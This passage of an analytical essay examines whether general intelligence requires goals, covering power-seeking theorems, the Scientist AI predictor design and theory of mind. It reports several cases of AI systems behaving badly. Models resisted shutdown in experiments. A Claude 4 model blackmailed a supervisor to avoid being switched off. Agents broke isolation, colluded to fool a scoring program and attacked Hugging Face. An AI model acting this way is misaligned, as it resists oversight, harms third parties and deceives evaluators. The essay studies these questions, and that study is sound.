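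POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount rate, which sets how much a reward at the next step counts compared with one now.
- V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would expect to collect from s onwards.
- R(s) is the reward for being in s already. The formula subtracts it because the agent can't affect it.
- E is the average over a range of reward functions, and (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a reward per step.

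Power is the ability to do well at many goals. If every state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. An agent that can either stay where it is forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

The main result concerns which actions are optimal for most reward functions. In a simple case, an agent can reach any one of four states and must then stay there forever. In one of them, it is switched off. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, it should go to the state with the highest reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and the off state has the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, the optimal policy is to avoid being switched off.

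The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes it optimal to be switched off, exchanging the off state's reward with that of a state the agent can reach by staying on makes staying on optimal. Every reward function that makes shutdown optimal therefore has a matching one that doesn't. Turner and colleagues used this to show that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the arrangements of any set of rewards, whenever staying on leaves the agent with at least a copy of the options it would have had otherwise. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raised this to at least three quarters for an environment with four places to stay, in line with the count of 18 out of 24. They suggest that for the computer game Pac-Man, dying immediately may be optimal for only one in a million reward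 functions.

The theorem doesn't prove that capable agents must protect themselves. An agent whose reward is highest in the off state, for example, can follow an optimal policy by going there directly. The theorem also counts reward functions without accounting for which ones developers choose or which goals training produces. Turner and colleagues assume optimal policies in their main results and leave the extension to trained systems for later work.

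Thorstad (2026) discusses one such extension, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any of the reward functions that give the best results in training. Under this assumption, the swapping argument applies again in a completely new situation, and the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that the assumption makes experience useless in new situations. An agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no more likely to leave an unattended albino snake alone than to steal it. Current models generalise much better than that, so the extension has little bearing on them. Experiments are needed to find out how far models generalise from training to unusual requests for shutdown.

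### Do capable systems have to maximise anything?

Omohundro also argued that capable systems will come to have clear and consistent goals. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling between the three cities, paying for every journey and never ending up better off. Omohundro expects that a system able to modify itself would remove all such weaknesses. It would then behave as if it assigned every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose whatever action had the highest expected utility. He based this on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

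The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that neither this theorem nor the others people cite show any such thing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the description if and only if they satisfy four conditions, but not that an agent will lose anything by violating them. One condition is completeness, which means that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

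Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent may be unable to decide, even if a dollar is added to the egg. If it were exactly indifferent between the egg and the album, it would choose the egg with the dollar. A trader could try to exploit this agent by offering the album for the egg and the dollar, and then the egg alone for the album. An agent that accepted both trades would lose a dollar for nothing. It can protect itself with a policy of never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, it would then refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. The policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, so it can have incomplete preferences without being exploited.

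One critic compared this to denying that impossibility theorems about voting exist just because Kenneth Arrow's theorem depends on assumptions. Thornley answered that he was rejecting a specific claim, that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose something worse than an available alternative. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states this claim more precisely and also concludes that it is false in general.

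Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, had pointed out another problem in 2018. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so we can't predict what a system will do just from knowing that it maximises utility. A calculator maximises a function that is 1 when it shows the right answer and 0 when it doesn't, but it won't stop anyone from taking out its batteries. We can infer that a system will protect itself only if its utility depends on states of the world, such as whether a finished proof exists next week.

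Together, these objections refute the idea that every capable system must, as a matter of mathematics, become a maximiser with goals about the world. They weaken Bostrom's argument less, because it assumes only an agent with a goal about the future and some skill at choosing means. For example, an agent that can't decide between the egg and the album still has to keep running to get either.

### Limited goals

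A more promising way to avoid convergent goals is to limit what the agent cares about. An agent whose goal ends with today's task has no reason to care whether anyone switches it off tomorrow. Bostrom warns that a limited goal may not be enough. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check its count again and again.

But Bostrom himself says this happens only if the agent has nothing better to do. Suppose the agent starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of having miscounted, and each check removes 99.9% of the remaining doubt. After two checks, the chance of an error is one in a billion, so even a very small penalty for using time or electricity would outweigh the benefit of a third. This doesn't show that developers can reliably train such a penalty into an agent.

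Many human goals seem to be limited in this way. A participant in the discussion of Soares's post compared them to an apple-pie business that opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without trying to stay open forever. Another replied that the owner still wants money and status, and holds on to those goals much more firmly. That may be true, but it means that an agent can easily drop a goal it adopted only for the sake of another.

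Thornley's work on incomplete preferences has led to a design for agents that don't care how long they run. Such an agent prefers one possible future to another only if the two are equally long. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained agents to move around a grid collecting coins. The agents could make the game longer by stepping on a button. The rewards encouraged them to choose the game's length at random and then collect as many coins as possible in the time available, and they learned to do both almost perfectly. Agents can therefore be competent at a task, at least in a very small world, without trying to stay in operation.

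Thorstad points out that this lowers performance. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long game offers 10, an agent that chooses each length half the time collects 5.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent always chooses the long game and collects 10. Developers who care mainly about performance will prefer the ordinary agent. Competition could therefore make an interest in staying on necessary in practice, even though competent agents without it are possible.

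In *Instrumental goals in advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2025) questions whether we should try to eliminate such goals. Drawing on Aristotle, he argues that an artefact's form and materials produce effects that its designers didn't intend, and that instrumental goals may be such effects rather than malfunctions. He concludes that we should understand, manage and direct them. His argument is about how to respond to instrumental goals, but it also gives some support to the view that they come with advanced systems. However, everything has unintended effects because of how it is made, including thermostats, so showing that resisting shutdown is one of them in a particular AI system takes further evidence. The success of the coin-collecting agents suggests that whether a system resists shutdown depends a great deal on its training.

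### Refusing to be switched off

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether language models resist being shut down, in an experiment that Thorstad calls the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, each of which the models had to run a command to get. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

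The researchers then added instructions to the prompt:

| Instruction about shutdown | o3 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% |
| Comply with shutdown | 2% | 0% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance to shutdown can arise in some leading systems and be hard to remove. Thorstad finds it unsurprising that resistance rates were high when models were not instructed to allow shutdown, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown was anything but an interruption. He also notes that the experiment involved a single, harmless task and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

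Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models had misunderstood their instructions. Thorstad reports that resistance to shutdown disappeared when they told three leading models how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down so that it could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

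That last result is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, since a system with such a drive should resist more when it learns that it is about to be wiped. Grok 4's results are also hard to reconcile with one, because a single emphatic sentence reduced its resistance from 67% to 2%. The models seem to have been weighing one instruction against another. But Grok 4 kept going in most runs after an explicit request to comply, which confusion alone doesn't explain very well. It may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems, like the program that had a reason to delay the technician. Announcing the shutdown after the last problem would help to separate these explanations, because a model with a drive to survive would still have a reason to resist, while one whose only goal was to finish would not.

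Anthropic reported a more dramatic case in 2025, which Thorstad also discusses. Its researchers gave a Claude 4 model fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail is hard to attribute to a badly worded instruction, but the researchers had planted both the threat of shutdown and the means of averting it. The case shows that a model can devise and act on such a plan, but it is much weaker evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary work.

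### The attack on Hugging Face

A similar pattern appeared outside an experiment on shutdown in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on cyber-security tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

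The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. Many agents then worked together to find a general way to fool the scoring program. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway.

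If METR is right, each subgoal led to the next. The agents had to satisfy the scorer to pass, they wanted to know how it worked so they could satisfy it, and they attacked another company to find out. The attack was far outside the task, but it required no desire for survival or power. Some agents even took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Information is on Bostrom's list of things that are useful for many goals, so the distinction between task subgoals and convergent ones is less clear in practice than in the lemma example.

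METR inferred the motive from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. Because there was so much material, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the activity was also missing from their data. Even so, the incident is stronger evidence than the shutdown experiments that a system pursuing an ordinary goal can do things nobody asked for, because no researcher had set it up to test for this.

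All the agents in the attack were trying to achieve a particular result and had some way to act on other computers. A system that only answers questions might have neither a goal nor a way to act on other computers, however much it knows about attacking them.

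## Intelligence without goals: the case of the pure predictor

A pure predictor would make predictions about nearly every subject, as forecasting programs do about the weather. If it could answer a very wide range of unfamiliar questions well, it would be generally intelligent without pursuing any goal. It is the strongest counterexample yet proposed to the claim that general intelligence requires goals.

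### Oracles, tools and services

The idea has several precursors. One is the oracle, which in AI research means a system that only answers questions. Early work on oracles, such as a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, was mostly about how to contain a superintelligence that might already have goals of its own. In the same year Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building "tool AI" instead. His example was Google Maps, which finds the best route and displays it but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it.

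In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", a collection of separate programs that would each do a limited job, such as translating or designing circuits. Some would develop new programs for new jobs, so the collection could learn to do anything, though no single program would have a long-term goal. His proposal counts against the need for one unified agent with wide-ranging goals, but it doesn't remove goals altogether, because some of the services would still act to bring about particular results.

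### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposed a system called Scientist AI with Cohen and other colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would generate theories that explain its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities, but it would not act on the world. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says that AI researchers have used human intelligence as a template. He says people can't separate their desires from their understanding, but he thinks machines can.

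LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, is trying to build the system. *The Scientist AI*, by its researchers Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They want the system to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and almost no goal-directedness.

They define a system as goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program favours winning. A program that learns to estimate the chance of a disease from scans favours neither "ill" nor "healthy", unless its developers count mistakes about ill patients double during training. If a third of patients with a certain scan are ill, the ordinary program learns to estimate 1/3 and the altered one learns to estimate 1/2. Developers might have good reasons for this change, but the altered program's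 estimates reflect a preference as well as the evidence.

### "X is true" and "someone said X"

A language model that learns to continue human text also learns how its writers try to persuade, sell or show off. LawZero's remedy is contextualisation, which means rewriting the training data so that each claim comes with its source. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the results of completed computations would appear as plain facts. Everything else would be recorded as something a certain source said at a certain time. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth would become the true statement that Ptolemy wrote that it does.

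The system then treats the claim as a hypothesis that may help to explain why somebody made it. Suppose the system starts with a 50% probability that a drug works. A laboratory reports that it does, and laboratories like this one report success for 80% of drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. The probability rises to 80%. If the only source is instead an advert from the manufacturer, which would have praised the drug whether or not it worked, the probability stays at 50%.

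The advert also illustrates how a system could predict agents without being an agent. The manufacturer's wish to sell is part of the best explanation of the advert, and the system can use that wish to predict next year's advert too, but nothing in the calculation gives the system itself a reason to sell anything.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set this out mathematically. The ideal answer to a question is the Bayesian posterior:

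P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

- y is the statement whose probability someone wants to know, and x is the context of the question.
- D_n is the dataset of n records.
- P_0 is the prior, a broad set of starting probabilities for possible explanations of the world. It might, for example, favour those with short descriptions.

Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for so many statements, so a neural network, Q, approximates it. The training objective reaches its minimum only when Q's outputs equal the posterior. A second trained component, the Explainer, generates hypotheses that might bear on a question, and Q estimates their probabilities. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the hypotheses. Q is therefore trained to judge facts even in fields where the data contain only opinions. Robert Wiblin, summarizing an interview with Bengio,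 describes this as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest because they depend only on the prior, the data and the kinds of explanation the system can represent. Honest answers can still be wrong, for instance if the data are poor.

The posterior answers every question as well as the prior and the data allow, yet it has no preference about what happens. So no theorem can show that answering questions well requires goals, unless it also assumes limited computing power. But the posterior, like Block's table of replies, would take far too many resources to build. Whether a feasible approximation could also do without goals is a practical question.

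### Keeping consequences out of training

Even a system trained only to predict can have an incentive to influence events, because its predictions affect what happens. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if its customers hear a reassuring forecast, and a 99% chance if they hear an alarming one and withdraw their money. If developers reward a program for accuracy once the outcome is known, it scores better with the alarming forecast, because the outcome is then easier to predict. With enough such rewards, it could learn to issue forecasts that cause banks to fail.

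The 2025 proposal was to have the system predict what would happen in an imaginary world where it doesn't exist or affects nothing. That removes the incentive, but the forecast would then be wrong about the real bank, because its customers do hear the forecast.

The 2026 design instead trains the network to answer questions such as "How likely is the bank to fail if the announced forecast is 99%?" The network learns from a fixed dataset, and developers never use the effects of its released answers to reward it or to choose which version to keep. They can add a later record of what happened to the bank to the dataset for a new training run, like any other fact. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of training consequence-invariant.

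For the bank, forecasts of 20% and 99% would each be accurate if announced, so something has to choose between them. In this design the scaffold chooses, using code that people can read and check, and it could be given a rule to prefer the less harmful forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such "what if you said" questions remains an open problem.

The mathematical definition of consequence-invariance relies on symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping them must not change how training proceeds. In one of the paper's examples, a counter moves left or right along a number line, and the forecast influences its direction. A predictor with the same symmetry can't steer the counter towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally towards −5. It could still steer the counter towards 0, which is its own mirror image.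 The definition therefore rules out some hidden goals but not all, and the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training is partly random, so it could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The safety argument depends on the assumption that a scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would increase the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this check, using it raises the probability of that harm above a set limit. To do so, it would typically have to underestimate the danger of many answers that work together to make the harm more likely.

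Bengio and colleagues group predictors into bands with about the same training loss, which here measures how far their answers are from the posterior. They then prove that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

- R_shell describes networks before training, when their settings are random. It is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band.

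To prove this, suppose that 70% of training runs are in one band at a given moment and 30% are in another. The overall chance of a dangerous predictor is 0.7 times the dangerous fraction in the first band plus 0.3 times the dangerous fraction in the second. Neither fraction can exceed C_bad × R_shell, so the overall chance, which is their weighted average, can't either.

The bound depends heavily on C_bad, as some invented numbers show. If one random predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can multiply that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. But if the feature that makes some predictors dangerous also helps them learn quickly, training might raise the dangerous fraction in a band from one in a billion to one in ten. C_bad would then be at least 100 million, and the upper bound on the chance of getting a dangerous predictor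 would be one in ten or higher.

The theorem doesn't rule this out. Its main condition is that training doesn't make dangerous predictors much more likely, and the argument for that condition is informal. Training contains no signal about the consequences of answers, so it doesn't directly favor dangerous predictors, and they could become more likely only through an accidental correlation.

The case for a small R_shell also has a weak point. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of them. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. The paper says this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence is a very poor assumption here, because a single blind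 spot, such as a failure to recognise gradual manipulation, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in a thousand had that blind spot, R_shell would be at least 0.001.

R_shell would be difficult to measure directly. Random settings almost never produce a network as accurate as a trained one, so sampling random networks and counting the dangerous ones would provide little information about the bands that matter. The paper acknowledges that tests could refute the claim that R_shell is small but couldn't establish it on their own.

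### A design without a finished system

Contextualisation is still only a list of requirements, with no completed method for turning the internet into attributed claims. The accuracy results are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit, so they don't show how good a predictor would be after any particular amount of training. They also rest on untested assumptions, for example that the best explanations of what people say will usually involve facts about the world. Safety is also relative to the posterior, so even a perfect predictor could miss a hazard that the data don't reveal.

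The 2026 paper leaves out misuse, honest mistakes, and the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) discusses the design as a set of requirements and argues that it needs independent verification and operational controls.

LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the project. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the next phase includes hiring researchers and securing computing power. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until somebody tests such a system on a wide range of tasks, Scientist AI is a fairly detailed proposal for a general predictor without goals rather than evidence that one can be built.

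### Who chooses the experiments?

Critics doubt that a system could make discoveries without acting. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, which responds to the 2025 proposal, argues that actively seeking information is the best way to do science. It also argues that a system can't learn what causes what just by observing. Suppose a survey finds that people who take a certain vitamin live longer. The vitamin may prolong life, or healthy people may be more likely to take it. If both explanations predict the same survey results, even a perfect reasoner can't choose between them without a further assumption or an experiment.

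That much is provable, but the reasoner doesn't have to run the experiment itself, because the dataset can include trials that other people ran. A commenter on the post pointed out that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author replied that a system relying on these would only be indexing human knowledge. This seems too dismissive, since a system could draw new conclusions from old data, and proving a new theorem takes no experiment.

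Existing data aren't always enough, though. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes an AI system that runs experiments to discover the laws governing a test reactor. Its developers gave one version a law learned from other tasks and didn't let it experiment. On ten new tasks, the law still led this version to the right variable. But it never found the right coefficients, which had to come from new measurements, and it completed none of the tasks.

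In 2025 Bengio and colleagues replied to this kind of worry by arguing that predictions can be turned into experimental designs. Suppose a biologist wants to find the smallest dose of an antibiotic that stops some bacteria growing, which could be anywhere up to 1,000 micrograms. The predictor only supplies the probability that each dose will work. A short program can then recommend the dose whose probability is closest to 50%, and the biologist tests it. The first recommendation is 500 micrograms. If that works, the next is 250, and if it doesn't, the next is 750. Ten experiments narrow the answer to within one microgram, whereas randomly chosen doses would take about 2,000.

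People have begun to consider similar arrangements for real research. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) suggests using forecasts to decide which AI experiments to fund when there are too many to run, though it also cites evidence that forecasts in the natural sciences have limited accuracy and calibration. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes a mode of research in which scientists choose the experiments and AI keeps checking the hypotheses against the results.

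A predictor also has to decide what to compute. When it considers a difficult conjecture, it can't examine every possible lemma, so it needs a way to pick promising ones. In Scientist AI, this is the Explainer's job. Bengio and colleagues also allow a learned component to choose searches and calculations, provided that its success is judged by whether it makes the answer more accurate, not by its effects on the world. Making the answer more accurate is still a goal, but it is limited to the question at hand.

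In practice, then, any system that makes many discoveries seems to have to choose what to find out. But the system can consist of a predictor and a biologist who does the choosing, so the objection doesn't show that the predictor needs goals.

### Goals that grow inside a predictor

A more worrying possibility is that training produces goals that developers didn't intend. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how a trained network might contain its own optimiser, a process that searches for ways to achieve some objective, and how that objective might differ from the one the network was trained on. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected humans for having children, though many now use contraception to avoid having them.

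Predictors probably need some internal search, because they have to predict people who search. To predict a chess grandmaster's next move reliably, a network has to be good at finding strong moves. But when it searches for White's next move, it pursues White's goal only as part of the prediction, much as a novelist can plan a murder for a character. The danger would come from a network that used search to pursue a lasting goal of its own.

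Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to think this unlikely for Scientist AI. The network keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan. Training never rewards it for influencing anything, and false answers that serve a plan move it further from the posterior, which increases its loss. They also require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, so that mistakes about them show up.

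These measures would probably work less well against a network with a hidden goal if it deceived only on a few rare questions, because those answers would add little to its average loss. The Explainer's written reasons could help expose the deception, but according to the paper, some of what a network knows may never appear in words. The design therefore only partly solves the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, which is called eliciting latent knowledge (the ELK in the title of Bengio's talk).

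If every feasible way of training a very good predictor also gave it goals, then goals would be necessary in practice. Neither Hubinger's argument nor the bound settles whether this is true. The question is how large C_bad is, and nobody has measured that.

### An agent made from a predictor

In Paul Christiano's example, a person keeps asking a predictor how to get more X. A short program can take that person's place. It lists some possible actions, asks the predictor which is most likely to get more X, carries out that action, and repeats. The program and the predictor together form an agent, even though the predictor itself never acts.

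Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be agentic even if its predictor isn't, and they want any agency to sit in scaffold code that people can inspect. People can also act on the predictor's answers. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* warns that if someone asks how to cure cancer, the answer might be a list of steps that includes building an agent to do it. Fornasiere and colleagues propose to stop users from asking what an agent would do, partly to prevent misuse. Their example is a request to predict how an expert chemist would make LSD.

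The objection is right about whole systems, but it makes goals necessary only by defining general intelligence to include carrying out tasks as well as working out how to do them. Under that definition, a predictor qualifies when it runs in a loop but not on its own. If excellent answers are enough, the predictor qualifies without the loop. Either way, the goal can be in the scaffold rather than in the predictor.

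### Tools against agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, gives the best-known argument that agents will outcompete tools. Part of the argument is economic: a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, so a company that lets its software act directly will be faster and cheaper. The essay also argues that a system that can choose its own data, experiments and calculations will learn more than one that takes whatever it is given, so agents should also become better at answering questions.

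The antibiotic example supports the second part, since using a program to choose the doses was about 200 times more efficient than picking them at random. But that program was a single fixed rule outside the predictor. For harder problems, learned strategies may well beat handwritten ones, and the most direct way to learn them is to reward a system for results. Bengio and colleagues say that training the predictor itself on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure that their design is meant to remove. They can allow only a restricted form of such learning, which could be a serious handicap.

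The market has so far developed as Gwern expected. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that the leading AI companies were concentrating on agents that can plan and act across almost all human tasks. If Gwern is right, competition makes goals necessary in practice, but that depends on what customers and governments accept. A hospital might prefer a slower system that only advises, and a law could require one. Gwern's argument also applies to whole products, so it doesn't prove that the model inside them must have goals of its own, unless learned agency turns out to beat a good scaffold by a wide margin.

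### Simulators, and what reward changes

Some people think that pure predictors with considerable general ability already exist. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, a writer using the name janus argued that a language model trained only to predict text is like a set of physical laws for text. On this view, the model can produce a priest's speech and then an atheist's reply without sharing either character's aims, just as the laws of physics don't share the aims of the people they apply to.

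Murray Shanahan and colleagues made a similar case in 2023, describing chatbots as playing roles. One of their examples is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. If the player gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, the chatbot may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies. The model seems to have had a range of possible continuations without committing to any of them, whereas a person would have had one object in mind.

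On this view, goals belong to the characters a model writes. Fornasiere and colleagues agree that a model of human text isn't goal-directed as a predictor, but say that scaffolding, instruction training or reinforcement learning can easily make it goal-directed. A character can also do real damage if a scaffold carries out what the character writes. *AI Safety* suggests that imitating human drives could explain some misbehaviour that doesn't serve the user's task, such as models breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by estimating what is true, without speaking as any character.

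The simulator view fits a model best before reinforcement learning. Suppose that people on a web forum answer a certain maths question correctly 30% of the time. A model that predicts the forum well gives the correct answer a probability of 30%. If developers then reward the model for correct answers, it will give that answer nearly every time, which makes it better at maths but worse at predicting the forum. Margaret Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on human feedback were similarly worse at predicting ordinary text.

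After such training, the model produces an answer because answers like it earned rewards. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training models to please people makes them "care" about the consequences of what they say. "Care" is a stronger word than the evidence supports, since a model could learn which answers people like without having any lasting goal. But when developers reward a model for completing long tasks with real tools, they select it for its effects on an environment, and it fits the definition of an agent much better than that of a predictor.

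LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that today's most powerful systems first learn to imitate text and then learn from rewards. These systems are therefore no longer pure predictors, which is some evidence that goals help in practice. It is weak evidence that goals are necessary, because nobody has put the same effort into a system that learns only to estimate what is true. As a cheap first experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further on attributed claims with their objective. Comparing that model with one that got the same amount of reward training would show how much ability the rewards add.

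A predictor of this kind would still need a lot of information about people. To give the laboratory's report more weight than the manufacturer's advert, it would have to estimate what each organisation knew and wanted.

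## Modelling other agents

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know and want. As Bakshi recounts, David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they tested whether chimpanzees have this ability. The best-known test for children is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green one. Children have to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because he doesn't know about the move. None of the three-year-olds got this right, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

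The test works only if Maxi's belief is false. If Maxi had watched his mother move the chocolate, a child could give the right answer just by pointing to where the chocolate is.

Someone can predict what Maxi will do by working out what information he has and what he wants, without knowing much about people. The same reasoning works for a dog that has buried a bone. This general capacity to model agents is different from knowledge of human psychology, such as knowing that people are embarrassed when they criticise a present in front of the person who gave it. A visitor from another planet could have the capacity without the knowledge. The claim that general intelligence requires theory of mind is much more plausible if "theory of mind" means the capacity, because the knowledge matters only to systems that deal with humans.

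### Cheaper than physics

People and animals are part of the environment, so a world model that leaves them out will be badly wrong about offices, roads and farms. A system could in principle predict their behaviour from physics, but a human body contains nearly 10^28 atoms. Dennett, who proposed the intentional stance, illustrated the problem in 1981 with a Martian who predicts everything by physics. In his example, a woman learns on the phone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon arrive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating the paths of an enormous number of particles.

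Another shortcut is to predict people's behaviour from past patterns, without modelling their beliefs and desires. A traffic engineer, for example, can predict rush-hour traffic from previous car counts. This works while circumstances stay much the same, but it works badly when people learn something new. Suppose each of ten colleagues may or may not have heard each of ten pieces of news, such as that a meeting has moved. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of who has heard what, so nobody could record how the office behaves in each. A system that tracks who has heard what needs only 100 yes-or-no entries and some general rules about how people act on what they know.

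In practice, a system therefore seems unable to predict agents in a wide range of unfamiliar situations without attributing something like beliefs to them. The argument doesn't apply to a system that never has to predict agents.

### What other players will expect

Sometimes the best action depends on what others expect. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and should guess 33. If everybody reasons this way, the average will be 33 and the best guess is 22. Repeating the reasoning gives 15, then 10, and eventually 0. Zero is the game's equilibrium, meaning that if everyone chose it, nobody could do better by changing their own number.

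In an experiment published in 1995, the economist Rosemarie Nagel had groups of students play this game. Their first guesses averaged about 37, so the winning number was about 24. Many guesses were close to 33 or 22, and none was 0. A player who followed the reasoning to its end and guessed 0 would have been almost as far from the winning number as one who guessed 50. To win, players had to judge how far the others would take the reasoning, which they couldn't work out by logic alone.

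A program with records of hundreds of first rounds could guess 24 without attributing thoughts to anyone. But if the organiser announces before the next game that last week's winning number was 5, the old records become a poor guide, and the program has to work out how the news will change what the players expect of one another.

In some competitive games, a player can avoid losing on average without predicting the opponent. If there are two hiding places and the hider chooses by tossing a coin, no seeker can do better than chance. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals by calculating an approximate equilibrium, without studying their individual habits. Even this calculation assumed opponents who wanted to win and could see only their own cards, which is a crude model of an agent. The approach is safe in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss,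 but in Nagel's game the equilibrium choice would have lost.

Cooperation can be harder without a model of the other agent. Rushby (2023), in *On Computational Mechanisms for Shared Intentionality And Speculation on Rationality and Consciousness*, describes a hundred small robots built to map a building together by exchanging preprogrammed kinds of message. He then imagines a robot, Alice, who wants to bridge a ravine with a fallen tree but can't move it alone. Another robot, Bob, could learn to crack nuts by watching her, but he can't learn about the bridge that way because it exists only as her plan. She has to explain it, perhaps by laying a twig across a scratch in the dirt. The best explanation depends on whether Bob already knows about log bridges, so Rushby concludes that she needs a theory of mind. His argument assumes that the robots may work differently inside, so that she can't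 copy the plan into Bob's memory. Identical copies of an AI system might be able to share plans that way.

Identical copies still have a coordination problem if they can't communicate. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) assigned a profession to each of two copies of a language model and asked them to choose the same word from a list of four. For a nurse and a pilot, the words might be "syringe", "runway", "uniform" and "water". If both copies know both professions, "uniform" is the natural choice. If only the pilot knows the other's profession, and both are aware of this, they should choose "syringe", because the nurse has no reason to think of runways. If neither knows the other's profession, "water" is the best choice.

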